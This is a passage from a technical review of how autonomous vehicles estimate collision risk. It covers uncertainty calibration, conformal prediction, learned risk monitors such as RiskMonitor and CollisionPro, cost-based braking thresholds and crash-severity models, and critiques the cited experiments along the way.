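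| Stated prediction error | Stated localization error | Runs that reached the goal | Average predicted risk | Time steps in collision | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too small | Too small | 88% | 0.09% | 4.8% | 1.04 |
| Too small | Too large | 47% | 0.04% | 5.3% | 1.16 |
| Too large | Too small | 95% | 1.59% | 4.1% | 0.13 |
| Too large | Too large | 67% | 0.76% | 4.8% | 0.20 |

The robot succeeded 95% of the time when only the stated prediction error was too large, but 67% of the time when both stated errors were too large. In the second case, it also drove faster, at 0.80 m/s instead of 0.72 m/s, and its predicted risk was half as high. Serfling and colleagues attribute this to probability dilution.

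Dilution could explain the halved risk and the higher speed, but the experiment does not isolate its effect. Success fell further, from 88% to 47%, when the prediction error was too small, so success can drop without both errors being inflated. The researchers also changed the localization error by adjusting the noise settings of the robot's position filter. Those settings affect the position estimate as well as its stated error, so the estimate itself may have become less accurate. A cleaner test would keep the estimate unchanged and scale only the covariance passed to the planner.

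Even in the most cautious setting, the predicted risk was 1.6%, while the robot was in collision in 4.1% of time steps. The square collision region described earlier may explain this gap. Its area is 0.64 m², but the researchers counted a collision whenever the centres of the robot and a pedestrian were less than 0.8 m apart, which corresponds to a circle with an area of 2.0 m². If the predicted positions are widely spread, using the smaller region makes the predicted risk about three times too low, which is more than enough to account for the gap.

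In the most cautious setting, the robot's estimates had a log loss of 0.13, compared with about 0.17 for a constant forecast that gave every time step the observed collision frequency. With both errors too large, the estimates scored 0.20 and the constant forecast would score about 0.19, so the estimates were no better than a constant. With prediction errors too small, they were far worse.

### Bounds that do not dilute

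One way to avoid dilution is to stop subtracting the positions on the far side. Xu and colleagues compute

$$P = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $d$ is the expected gap between the vehicles and $\sigma$ is the error in the direction between them. This is the probability that the other car is anywhere beyond the near edge of the collision region, including places where it would have passed the ego vehicle completely. Mathematicians call everything on one side of a straight line a half-plane. Because the half-plane contains the whole collision region, the result is never below the overlap probability.

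As the error grows, the 1.5 m gap becomes negligible compared with the width of the bell curve. The edge of the half-plane is then almost at the centre of the curve, with about half the probability on each side, so the bound levels off at 0.5.

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, propose a different figure for satellites. They ask how often a measurement would show a distance at least as large as the observed one if the objects were only just touching. For the lane-keeping car, this gives the overlap formula with a plus sign in place of the minus sign:

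$$C = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{1.5}{\sigma}\right) + \Phi\!\left(-\frac{5.5}{\sigma}\right)$$

| Sideways error | Overlap probability | Half-plane bound | Confidence figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.0013 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 |
| 1 m | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 3.3 m | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 10 m | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| 30 m | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.91 |

When the data are very poor, the confidence figure approaches 1 because they can't rule out a collision. The figure is not the probability of a collision, so it should not be multiplied by severity or added up over road users. Its advantage is a known error rate. In Cunen and colleagues' simulations of satellites that were only just on a collision course, the method wrongly gave more than 95% confidence in a miss for only 5% of datasets, however noisy the data. The standard calculation gave higher confidence in a miss as the noise increased.

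Both alternatives make a vehicle with poor data very cautious. The half-plane bound falls below Xu and colleagues' threshold of 0.01 only when the expected gap is at least 2.3 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 3.3 m, that gap is 7.7 m, which is wider than two lanes.

Xu and colleagues also write that noisier localization raises the estimated risk for every manoeuvre, but this is true only if the expected gap is positive. They measure the gap between circles that enclose the vehicles, and in the cut-in case those circles overlap by 1.4 m when the cars are side by side. The bound then starts at 0.998 and falls towards 0.5 as the error grows. This decrease is harmless with a threshold of 0.01, because the bound stays above it, but would matter with a threshold of 0.6.

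*U-OBCA* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) plans for the worst error distribution within a set distance of a bell curve, rather than assuming that errors follow a bell curve. It still assumes that the covariance is known, so it protects more against a wrong distribution shape than against stated uncertainty that is too small or too large.

### Correcting the stated errors

The easiest correction is to rescale a trained predictor's outputs. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. For example, dividing by 2.8 changes overconfident probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 to 0.8 and 0.2. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) cites work by Ozkan and colleagues in which this method lowered a driving predictor's calibration error from 0.043 to 0.038 without reducing its accuracy.

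Rescaling can't separate cases for which the predictor gives the same output. If engineers applied it to *CoSel*'s risk figures for a vehicle using only its own detections, every path with a predicted risk of zero would get 0.07. That would be right on average but would make the vehicle hesitate on empty roads.

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues prefer to correct the stated uncertainty during training. Most Gaussian predictors learn by minimising the log loss of the recorded positions, which the researchers argue pushes the squared, scaled errors towards zero. Their replacement loss compares the full distribution of those errors with the one a correct Gaussian would produce, and adds a separate penalty for inaccurate positions. On pedestrian data, it made the confidence levels of several predictors more reliable.

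The explanation that log loss causes overconfidence seems incomplete. For a given set of position errors, the log loss is lowest when the stated variance equals the average squared error, so it does not reward overconfidence in itself. A more likely cause is that the network overfits its training data, learns variances that match its small errors there, and then makes larger errors on new data. The new penalty also pools many pedestrians, so overconfidence about some could cancel underconfidence about others.

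Ensembles help with cases that the training data cover poorly. Engineers train several networks separately and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, describes a version that takes less computation, which runs one network several times with random parts switched off.

*Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction* (Marvi, Rist and colleagues, 2025) presents a network that outputs a distribution over the mode probabilities in a single run. The spread of this distribution reflects how much evidence supports each probability. For example, a cut-in probability of 0.2 has a standard deviation of 0.12 if it is based on the equivalent of 10 similar cases, but 0.013 if it is based on 1,000.

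Networks trained on the same recordings can make the same wrong prediction. Adding the differences between their predictions to the covariance is also risky, because it can raise the stated uncertainty past the point where the overlap probability starts to fall. Computing a separate collision probability for each network avoids this second problem.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the size of a region from a predictor's past errors, without assuming that they follow a bell curve. In the common split version, engineers set aside $n$ recorded scenes that the predictor did not train on. They compute the prediction error in each, sort the errors, and take the one at position

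$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

as the radius of the region around every new prediction. With 999 scenes and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the 900th smallest error. The region then contains the true position with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$, however poor the predictor is. A poor predictor simply gets large regions. The 90% regions for the constant-velocity model on nuScenes would have a radius of about 24 m, which is useless for deciding whether a car will stay in its lane.

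Zhang and Alanwar get smaller regions by drawing a separate box around each mode. The sides of their boxes are a third to half as long as those of a standard conformal region.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the new scene and the recorded ones could swap places without changing the statistics. Successive frames from one drive do not meet this condition, and neither do turning cars if the recordings show only cars driving straight. In the nuScenes test, methods that accounted for the change in conditions raised coverage from 66.9% to 90.5%. Such methods need some information about how the new conditions differ from the recorded ones.

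Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is only an average over all scenes. If one car in five cuts in, an 80% region could miss every cut-in and still be valid. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) reduces this problem by calibrating each type of driving scenario separately. Rare scenarios then have few recordings to calibrate with, and a 99.99% guarantee for one type of scenario needs at least 9,999 recordings of it.

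A planner also needs each road user's whole path to stay inside the predicted regions, and separate guarantees for each time step do not ensure this. *When Environments Shift* (2026) builds regions with a guarantee that covers all time steps and road users at once, and enlarges them to allow for a limited change in conditions.

Adaptive versions keep adjusting while the vehicle drives. In the method that Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, the software updates its target after each prediction:

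$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - m_t)$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 if the true position fell outside the region and 0 if it did not, and $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. Misses make later regions larger, and hits slowly shrink them. Over a long drive, the share of misses approaches $\alpha$ even if traffic changes unexpectedly. But with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, it takes about a dozen misses in a row for the region to cover the whole road.

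### Noticing an unfamiliar scene

A vehicle can also monitor its recent prediction errors and slow down or ask for help when they grow. The classic method, CUSUM, keeps a running total:

$$S_t = \max\!\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{f_1(e_t)}{f_0(e_t)}\right)$$

where $f_0$ is the distribution of errors in familiar traffic and $f_1$ the distribution expected after a change. The total stays near zero while errors look normal, and the software raises an alarm when it passes a threshold.

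Suppose the standard deviation of the errors doubles from its usual 0.5 m. With a threshold of 7, the alarm comes after about nine errors. False alarms are guaranteed to be at least about 1,100 errors apart on average, which is less than two minutes at ten errors a second. Doubling the threshold doubles the delay but raises that minimum average to 33 hours. These figures assume that successive errors are independent, which they rarely are.

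Guo and Su (2025) found in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* that errors alternate between low and high levels even in ordinary driving, so they adjust the threshold to the current level. Their 2026 method works without a detailed description of the errors after the change, and it shortened detection delays on three driving datasets.

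*Forecasting the Past* (2026) bases its warning on the predictor's gradients, which indicate how much training on a scene would change the network. The tests cover new weather, cities and times of day, as well as manoeuvres removed from the training data.

Monitoring prediction errors works best for conditions that last, such as snow or an unfamiliar city. A 3-second prediction can be checked only after 3 seconds, and by then the ego vehicle in the cut-in case has already reached the other car. Checking half-second predictions gives an earlier warning, but a predictor can be accurate half a second ahead and still be wrong about where the car is going.

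## Learning collision risk directly from data

In the explicit calculation, errors carry over from each step to the next, so a small heading error can produce a high collision probability. Later steps also can't recover information that an earlier one dropped. If the track holds only position, heading and speed, a flashing indicator has no effect on the result.

Some vehicles also lack the covariances that the formulas need. An end-to-end planner is a neural network, or several trained together, that turns sensor data into a planned path. Many of these planners also predict paths for other road users, with a probability for each mode but no covariance. Several research groups have therefore trained networks to output a risk score directly.

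### Monitoring a planner without changing it

In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues present RiskMonitor, a small network that estimates whether an end-to-end planner's path will lead to a collision. The planner is frozen, so training the monitor does not change how the vehicle drives.

The planner's collision loss is a penalty that is positive when a planned path comes too close to another road user's recorded path. RiskMonitor is trained to predict whether this loss is positive. One version, RiskMonitor-T, uses only the planner's tokens, the lists of numbers from which the planner computes its own path and those of other road users. RiskMonitor-G also uses each road user's predicted position relative to the planned path at six moments over the next 3 s.

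A "collision" here means coming within 1.0 m of a road user. In the cut-in case, a car that keeps its lane stays 1.5 m from the ego vehicle and would not count, but one that drifts 0.6 m closer would, even though the two never touch. By this definition, between 7.4% and 8.1% of plans on the nuScenes recordings led to a collision, depending on the planner. One of the planners, UniAD, has a collision rate of 0.6% at 3 s in the standard evaluation, which applies a final correction to the plan and counts only overlapping outlines.

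Xiong and colleagues compared RiskMonitor with a simple rule that checks whether the most probable path of any detected road user comes within 1.0 m of the plan. The table shows precision, the share of alarms that were correct, at thresholds that catch 50% or 70% of collisions.

| Planner | Rule, 50% caught | RiskMonitor-G, 50% caught | Rule, 70% caught | RiskMonitor-G, 70% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
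| UniAD | 57.9% | 63.1% | 19.3% | 37.2% |
| VAD | 27.7% | 46.5% | 11.1% | 37.4% |
| GenAD | 66.0% | 59.3% | 14.7% | 42.8% |
| SparseDrive | 72.8% | 54.3% | 15.2% | 36.8% |

The rule does well on the collisions it can detect. On two planners its precision at 50% is higher than RiskMonitor-G's, though the difference is not statistically significant. But it gives a score of zero to every plan that no predicted path comes near, and those plans account for roughly half of the collisions. RiskMonitor-G can still rank them by risk.

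RiskMonitor-G also outperformed an explicit probability calculation on all four planners, but that calculation was a weak baseline. It treated other road users as points without enlarging the ego vehicle's outline to compensate, and it combined the six time steps as if they were independent. Since the planners supplied no covariance, the researchers assumed one based on the ego vehicle's width. Other choices of covariance changed the results only a little, but nobody tested a calculation that corrected the point and independence assumptions.

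Between 10.6% and 20.7% of the collisions involved a road user that the planner had not detected. An explicit calculation assigns no risk to such a road user, whereas RiskMonitor-T ranked these collisions above safe plans 82% to 89% of the time. Some plans are probably riskier than others, such as those for driving through dense traffic, so RiskMonitor-T may have managed this even if the tokens contained no trace of the missing road user. A simpler network that used only the planning token, not the tokens for other road users, ranked collisions in general above safe plans about 80% of the time. With a threshold that raised alarms on 10% of safe plans, RiskMonitor-T caught a smaller share of the collisions with undetected road users than of the others. On UniAD, the researchers also had to leave out 1,369 of 6,019 frames because the planner was tracking no vehicle, so the monitor had nothing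 to score.

### How the mix of cases changes precision

The researchers also tested RiskMonitor in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that generates realistic camera images of dangerous situations. There, RiskMonitor-G caught half of UniAD's collisions with a precision of 95.0%, compared with 63.1% on nuScenes. The monitor had not become better at telling dangerous plans from safe ones. Precision depends on the share of plans that lead to a collision, $\pi$:

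$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Here $r$ is the share of collisions that the monitor catches and $f$ is the share of safe plans that trigger an alarm. On nuScenes, $\pi$ is 8.1% for UniAD and the monitor catches half the collisions with a precision of 63.1%, so $f$ is about 2.6%. In the simulated test, $\pi$ is 50.4%, and the same $r$ and $f$ give a precision of 95%, almost exactly the measured value. If only one plan in a thousand led to a collision, the same monitor would have a precision of 2%.

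One situation can trigger several alarms in a row, so counting single plans also doesn't measure how often a passenger would notice an alarm. Xiong and colleagues therefore grouped consecutive alarms into events. With one false alarm every two minutes, RiskMonitor-G detected between 34% and 54% of collision episodes. With one every 30 seconds, it detected 71% to 84%. The nuScenes validation data contain only 50 minutes of driving, too little to measure how the monitor would perform at one false alarm an hour.

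### Braking on the monitor's alarms

In NeuroNCAP, the researchers also used the alarms to trigger the brakes. Once the risk score passed a threshold, the car braked at up to 6 m/s² until it stopped, and it stayed stopped. The table shows how often UniAD collided in these tests.

| Situation | No monitor | Rule | RiskMonitor-T | RiskMonitor-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 36.6% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
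| Road user approaching from the front | 85.2% | 81.6% | 43.6% | 55.6% |
| Road user approaching from the side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Average | 63.9% | 33.3% | 26.5% | 23.7% |

These results show that the alarms often come early enough to be useful. They don't show that the monitor brakes only when it should, because every simulated situation is dangerous and needless braking isn't penalized. The comparison included no system that braked at the start of every run. If such a system had done as well as RiskMonitor-G, the lower collision rate would be little evidence that the risk estimate is good.

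RiskMonitor's output lies between 0 and 1, but it is also not yet a probability. Collisions are rare in the training data, so the researchers weighted them so that collisions and non-collisions counted equally. A monitor that had learned nothing would therefore output about 0.5 for every plan, although only about 8% of plans lead to a collision. Xiong and colleagues suggest temperature scaling as a later improvement, but this only divides the raw scores by a constant, so a score of zero would stay at zero and still correspond to an output of 0.5. The correction would also need to subtract a constant from the raw scores.

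### Learning the probability of a collision by a given time

Steinecker, Luettel and Maehlisch (2024), in *Collision Probability Distribution Estimation via Temporal Difference Learning*, trained a network called CollisionPro to output the probability of a collision within 0.1 s, within 0.2 s, and so on up to 2 s. Training counts each collision once, however long the outlines overlap, so the software doesn't need to combine overlap probabilities from separate instants. Dividing the difference between neighbouring outputs by 0.1 s gives the average collision probability rate for the interval between them.

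A straightforward way to train such a network is to wait 2 s and record whether a collision happened. Temporal-difference learning also uses the network's own later estimates. In its simplest form, the training target for a collision within $i$ steps is

$$G_i(t) = c_{t+1} + p_{i-1}(t+1)$$

where $c_{t+1}$ is 1 if a collision happens in the next step and 0 otherwise, and $p_{i-1}(t+1)$ is the network's estimate one step later for the remaining time. After a collision, the second term is zero. The shortest horizon learns only from what actually happens, and each longer one builds on the horizons below it.

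Suppose one car in five switches on its indicator in the next step. The network estimates a collision probability of 0.7 for those cars and 0.075 for the others. The average target for the step before is $0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.075 = 0.20$. The network can learn this value even from recordings in which no collision followed. Steinecker and colleagues used a mixture of such targets, computed from up to ten steps ahead. They also added penalties for probabilities outside 0 to 1 and for probabilities that fell as the horizon grew.

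The network was trained in the CARLA driving simulator, in a small town with 30 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians. Other drivers often sped, ran red lights or followed too closely, and the ego vehicle drove 25% above the speed limit. The 2,000 training runs included 744 collisions. The network's input was a simplified top-down image of the road at three successive moments, including the ego vehicle's intended path.

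On 50 new collisions, the estimated probability exceeded 0.2 in 98% of cases during the last 0.4 s before impact. Between 1.6 s and 2.0 s before impact, it exceeded 0.2 in only 38% of cases, although it exceeded a lower threshold of 0.0125 in 88%. Steinecker and colleagues attribute much of the drop from 98% to 38% to unpredictable driver behaviour. That seems reasonable, since even a perfect estimate would be low for a driver who has given no sign of a dangerous manoeuvre.

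They did not report a false-alarm rate, arguing that the absence of a collision doesn't contradict a predicted probability. That is true of a single case, but outcomes over many cases can contradict the predicted probabilities. Their measure of over- and underestimation approached zero during training, which is encouraging but weak evidence, because a network that always predicted the average collision frequency would achieve the same. A reliability diagram would have been more informative.

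CollisionPro handles rare collisions more carefully than RiskMonitor. Its training sampled moments that led to collisions ten times as often as other moments but gave each a tenth of the weight, so the oversampling should not inflate the probabilities. The estimates still reflect the reckless traffic in the simulator. Steinecker and colleagues argue that engineers can select dangerous situations for training without distorting the estimates, because the network estimates the probability for each situation separately. This holds only if the input shows everything that makes a situation dangerous. A reckless driver looks much like a careful one until the car swerves, so a network trained among reckless drivers will overestimate the risk from careful ones.

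The probabilities also apply only if the ego vehicle keeps driving as it did in training. To compare braking with holding speed, a planner needs a separate probability for each, which the researchers leave to future work. The 2 s horizon is another limit. In the cut-in case, a collision 3.0 s away enters the horizon only after one second, when the gap has shrunk to 20 m and the required deceleration has risen from 1.7 to 2.5 m/s².

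### Learning from ordinary driving

Crashes are scarce outside simulators, so Jiao and colleagues trained their generalised surrogate safety measure (GSSM) on ordinary driving without any crash or risk labels. A network learns how much space road users normally keep in a given context, such as their speeds, directions and the weather. A spacing much smaller than normal gets a high score. In the version that Li and colleagues describe, the score for a spacing $s$ in context $X$ is

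$$R = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln s - \mu(X)}{\sigma(X)}\right)$$

where $\mu(X)$ and $\sigma(X)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of normal spacing. The score is the share of normal interactions with more space than this one. If the median spacing is 20 m and $\sigma$ is 0.5, a 10 m gap scores 0.92. In a slow queue with a median of 5 m and the same $\sigma$, it scores 0.08.

A score of 0.92 means that 8% of normal interactions are even closer, and almost all of those end safely, so the score is not a 92% chance of a collision. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) makes the same point about near-misses in general, which can be used to estimate a crash probability only after a further statistical step, extreme value theory.

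Jiao argues in *Proactive Collision Risk Quantification in Multi-directional Traffic Interactions* that interactions without a collision provide more information about collision risk than those with one. They are certainly far more common, but data from ordinary driving shows only which situations are unusual, and those are not always the dangerous ones. If most drivers on a motorway follow too closely, a network trained on them will learn that close following is normal. It may also give a high risk score to a harmless situation it has rarely encountered.

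GSSM nevertheless did well on the SHRP2 crashes, where the explicit measures had done poorly. With a threshold that caught at least 90% of crashes, 94% of its warnings were correct, compared with 76% for the best explicit measure that Li and colleagues tested.

Li and colleagues' own network learns from comparisons instead. It takes 13 facts about two vehicles, including their sizes, speeds and spacing, and outputs a score $R$. Training adjusts the scores so that the probability of situation $a$ being riskier than situation $b$ is

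$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_a - R_b)}}$$

The training pairs come from three kinds of comparison. A moment shortly before a crash or near-crash should get a higher risk score than an earlier moment in the same event. Any moment in such an event should score higher than one from safe driving. Any situation should score higher after the researchers artificially reduce the gap or raise the closing speed. The 180 dangerous sequences and 129 safe ones yielded about 10,000 pairs per run.

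On the SHRP2 crashes, this network matched GSSM's precision and warned an average of 6.0 s before impact, compared with 2.6 s for GSSM. It also gave fewer false alarms when required to detect nearly every crash. This suggests that even a few dangerous events provide information that ordinary driving does not. The benefit was much smaller when Li and colleagues retrained GSSM using comparisons within events, which raised its precision on the 100-Car events only from 97.2% to 97.4%.

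The long warning times may partly result from the test's design. The 100-Car recordings of dangerous events start at least 4.5 s before impact, and the network warned 4.3 s ahead on average, so many alarms must have come soon after the recording began. The network was trained to rate every moment of a dangerous event as riskier than safe driving, even before anything had gone wrong. The safe sequences also excluded any braking or acceleration above 1.5 m/s². Avoiding a collision in the cut-in case takes 1.7 m/s², so the safe examples would not have included a driver who reacted to a cut-in calmly and in good time. The false-alarm rate could be considerably higher in ordinary traffic than in the test.

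These scores also only rank situations. A score difference of 2 means an 88% probability that one situation is riskier than the other, but the chance of a crash in both could be about one in ten or about one in a million.

Explicit measures may still be competitive with learned ones. *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* tested its formula, which needs no training, on 658 reconstructed crashes and 44,180 ordinary conflicts. The formula ranked moments from the last 1.5 s before a crash above the worst moment of an ordinary conflict 93% of the time, compared with 46% to 87% for other explicit measures. The comparison included no learned measure, and Li and colleagues did not test this formula, so it is unclear whether the formula or a learned measure would do better on the same crashes.

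### Anticipating crashes from video

Dashcam footage contains cues that are usually missing from a track, such as brake lights, a wet road or a pedestrian looking at a phone. Li and colleagues summarise about a decade of research on networks that use this footage to predict crashes. Early systems, such as one by Chan and colleagues (2017), combined information from successive frames into a crash score. Yao and colleagues (2019) instead predicted where each object would appear next and treated large errors as a sign of danger. Zhao and colleagues (2025) predict when a crash will happen, which is closer to what a planner needs.

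Labelling crash videos is a persistent problem. If every frame has the label "crash", the network learns that a quiet street several seconds before the impact is as dangerous as the impact itself. RiskProp (Zou et al., 2026) relies only on the label of the collision frame and passes the risk backwards to earlier frames during training, which produces risk scores that rise more smoothly before a crash. CollisionPro similarly uses later estimates to train earlier ones.

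A model that scores well on recorded crashes may still not be useful for driving. A dashcam video may show two other cars colliding, which matters to the ego vehicle only if its own path leads there. The camera car's path is also fixed in the recording, so the score cannot be used to tell whether a different plan would have been safer. Vision-language models, which take images and respond in words, face a similar problem. Xiong and colleagues note that researchers have developed failure detectors for these models with uses such as driving in mind, but have tested them only on fixed datasets, without checking whether a vehicle could act on the warnings.

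### Adding explicit geometry to a learned monitor

Learned scores are most useful where the explicit calculation lacks an input, such as when a road user is undetected or the planner provides no covariance. Their errors are harder to trace, because engineers can check the track, the mode probabilities and the covariance behind a wrong explicit estimate but can't interpret a token in the same way. Engineers would probably also have to retrain the monitor whenever they changed the planner. Xiong and colleagues found that tokens contain patterns specific to each recorded drive, so a monitor may do worse on new roads than on those in its training data.

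Simulated crashes only partly make up for the shortage of real ones. Li and colleagues measured the share of safe sequences that triggered no false alarm when their network caught at least 90% of dangerous events. This share averaged 97% after training on real events but only about 20% after training on simulated ones. Adding simulated events to a small set of real ones raised it from 71% to about 84%, but the benefit almost disappeared with more real data. CollisionPro's results, which come entirely from simulation, may therefore not carry over to real traffic.

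Hybrids give the network the geometry directly, so it has less to learn from rare events. When RiskMonitor was tested on UniAD with a threshold that caught 30% of collisions on nuScenes, its precision was 41% with tokens alone and 74% with the relative positions added. Precision reached 93% when the network also scored each road user separately and added the highest of those scores to the total. The separate scores make errors somewhat easier to trace, because engineers can check which road user raised the risk. Adding the exact overlap between outlines brought no further improvement, presumably because the network could already compute it from the positions.

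Li and colleagues built a simpler hybrid, a weighted sum of GSSM and two explicit measures, time advantage and the Emergency Index. It has so few adjustable numbers that engineers can see how much each measure contributes to a warning. On the 100-Car events, the hybrid detected at least 90% of dangerous sequences without a false alarm. They reported no result for it on the SHRP2 crashes, where the two explicit measures did much worse.

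Errors in the explicit predictions can also make a hybrid less reliable. When another road user approached from the front in NeuroNCAP, a vehicle using RiskMonitor-G collided more often than one using RiskMonitor-T. The simple rule prevented almost none of these collisions, so the planner's predicted paths were probably poor, and adding them may have made the monitor worse. A vehicle could run both versions and brake when either raises an alarm, but this would cause more false alarms.

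## Deciding when an estimate should trigger braking

Whether a vehicle should brake at a collision probability of 0.2 depends on how harmful needless braking is compared with failing to prevent a collision. Needless braking annoys passengers and can cause the car behind to run into the ego vehicle, but failing to brake for an impending collision can kill someone.

Motro, Ghosh and Bhat (2017), in *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection*, turn this comparison into a rule. Let $C_{\text{false}}$ be the cost of braking when no collision was coming, and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of failing to brake before one. If the collision probability is $P$, carrying on costs $P\,C_{\text{miss}}$ on average and braking costs $(1-P)\,C_{\text{false}}$. Braking is cheaper when

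$$P > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If braking needlessly has a loss of 1 and failing to brake before a collision has a loss of 99, the threshold is a collision probability of 0.01. In the cut-in case, where the probability is 0.2, the expected loss is 19.8 for carrying on and 0.8 for braking.

Each action has its own threshold, because a needless touch of the brakes does less harm than a needless emergency stop. If the harm of a missed collision is rated 99 and that of the needless action 0.1, 1 or 10, the thresholds are 0.001, 0.01 and 0.09. A vehicle can therefore ease off early and brake hard only when the evidence is stronger.

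The rule assumes that braking always prevents the collision. If it prevents only a share $e$ of collisions, $e\,C_{\text{miss}}$ replaces $C_{\text{miss}}$ in the formula. At $e = 0.5$, the threshold doubles to about 0.02. Oddly, a vehicle that detects a hazard late then needs a higher collision probability to justify braking, because braking will probably fail to prevent the collision. But late braking usually still reduces impact speed, and the formula omits this benefit if the cost counts only whether a collision happens.

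The rule also considers only two options, braking now or not braking at all. In the cut-in case, the ego vehicle could wait one second and then brake only if the other car had begun to move over. It would brake in about one case in five instead of every time, but at 3.3 m/s² instead of 2.0 m/s². Waiting is better if the firmer braking is less than five times as undesirable as the gentler braking, provided the tracker detects the manoeuvre by then.

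An error in the estimated probability matters only if it changes the decision. Motro and colleagues prove that an estimate wrong by $\epsilon$ adds at most $\epsilon\,(C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}})$ to the expected cost. If needless braking has a cost of 1 and a missed collision has a cost of 99, an error of 0.01 adds at most 1, the same as braking needlessly once. Their formula requires about 106,000 random samples to keep the sampling error below 0.01 with 99% confidence. A sharper version of the same inequality requires about 26,000, which is still a lot to draw for every plan and road user.

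### When dangerous moments are rare

Suppose one assessment in 10,000 is of a dangerous situation, and an alarm goes off in 99% of dangerous situations and 0.1% of safe ones. In a million assessments, it gives 99 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so about 9% of its alarms are correct. At ten assessments a second, it gives about 36 false alarms an hour.

By the cost rule, the vehicle should still brake at these alarms, because their 9% chance of being correct is well above the 1% threshold. But if only one assessment in ten million is dangerous, that chance falls to 0.01% and the vehicle should ignore the alarm. The chance equals the threshold when about one assessment in 98,000 is dangerous.

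A common remedy for false alarms is to brake only after several alarms in a row. However, false alarms at successive scans are seldom independent, because a phantom track or a bad heading estimate usually lasts for several scans. If a false alarm has a 50% chance of repeating at the next scan, requiring two in a row raises the share of correct alarms only from 9% to 16%. If false alarms were independent, the same rule would raise it to 99%.

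Each extra scan also adds 0.1 s of delay. In the cut-in case, the car has room for this delay: requiring five alarms instead of one uses up another 4 m of the gap and raises the necessary braking from 2.0 to 2.4 m/s². The margin is smaller if a pedestrian steps out 12 m ahead of a car driving at 10 m/s. With a half-second delay and braking at 8 m/s², the car stops with 0.75 m to spare. With another 0.4 s of delay, it hits the pedestrian at 7.2 m/s (26 km/h). Uber had programmed a one-second pause before hard braking into the test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

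It seems better to vary the number of required alarms with the time left, so that the vehicle waits for confirmation only while it can still stop afterwards.

### How bad the collision would be

A fixed penalty for missed collisions gives a scraped bumper the same weight as a fatal crash. If harm instead grows with the square of the closing speed, a missed collision with a penalty of 99 at 10 m/s has a penalty of 396 at 20 m/s. With a penalty of 1 for unnecessary braking, the collision probability that triggers braking then falls from 0.01 to about 0.0025.

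Tejada and Legius, in *Towards a Quantitative “Safety” Metric for Autonomous Vehicles*, multiply three probabilities, modelled on the way carmakers classify electronic faults:

$$R = P(\text{hazard}) \times \left(1 - P(\text{avoided})\right) \times P(\text{severe injury} \mid \text{hazard})$$

In the cut-in case, a 20% chance of a cut-in, a 95% chance of avoiding the crash and a 10% chance of severe injury in a crash would give a risk of 0.001. This figure is awkward as a trigger for braking because it includes the chance of avoiding the crash. The risk stays close to zero while the vehicle can still brake in time and jumps once it no longer can, so the vehicle needs to act before the jump.

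Tolksdorf and colleagues include the point of impact. They cover each car with three circles, for the front, middle and rear, and give each of the nine possible pairs its own severity function. Each function multiplies a weight, a term for the two masses and a term for the speeds. The weight is 20 when the front of one car hits the middle of another, 5 when two fronts collide, and 1 for any contact with a rear. Where several pairs touch at once, the software averages their severities. This adds less than 0.01 ms to a collision-probability calculation of about 0.4 ms.

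In a simulated test, a car drove at 50 km/h into the side of a stationary ego vehicle. The risk peaked at 1.21 when the car was aimed at the middle, 1.07 at the front and 0.69 at the rear, in units of 100,000. These values are much closer together than the weights, probably because the assumed errors were so large. With a standard deviation of 1.5 m in position and 1.5 rad (86 degrees) in heading, the software can hardly predict which parts of the cars will touch.

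The speed terms are also doubtful. For a rear-end collision, the model uses the difference of the squared speeds, $v_e^2 - v_o^2$, where $v_e$ is the ego vehicle's speed and $v_o$ is the other car's. But the energy that can deform the cars depends on the square of the closing speed, $(v_e - v_o)^2$. In the cut-in case, the model's term is 300 and the squared closing speed is 100, so the model makes the impact three times too severe. It underestimates the severity of head-on collisions, because it uses $v_e^2 + v_o^2$ instead of $(v_e + v_o)^2$. At the test speeds of 15 and 5 m/s, a head-on collision releases four times as much energy as a rear-end one, but the model's speed term is only a quarter larger. A planner that used these terms would be too willing to risk a head-on crash to avoid a rear-end one. The method accepts any severity function, so this is easy to correct.

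### Whose harm counts

The formula of Tejada and Legius counts injuries to the vehicle's own passengers. By that measure, running over a pedestrian carries almost no risk.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that can minimise the risk to its own vehicle ("egoistic"), the risk to others ("altruistic") or the average of the two ("collective"). In 683 simulated scenarios of junctions, merges and motorway driving, the collective planner lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% compared with the egoistic one, and raised the risk to its own vehicle by 7.5% to 8.7%. At one T-junction, the egoistic planner turned in front of an approaching car, while the collective one waited.

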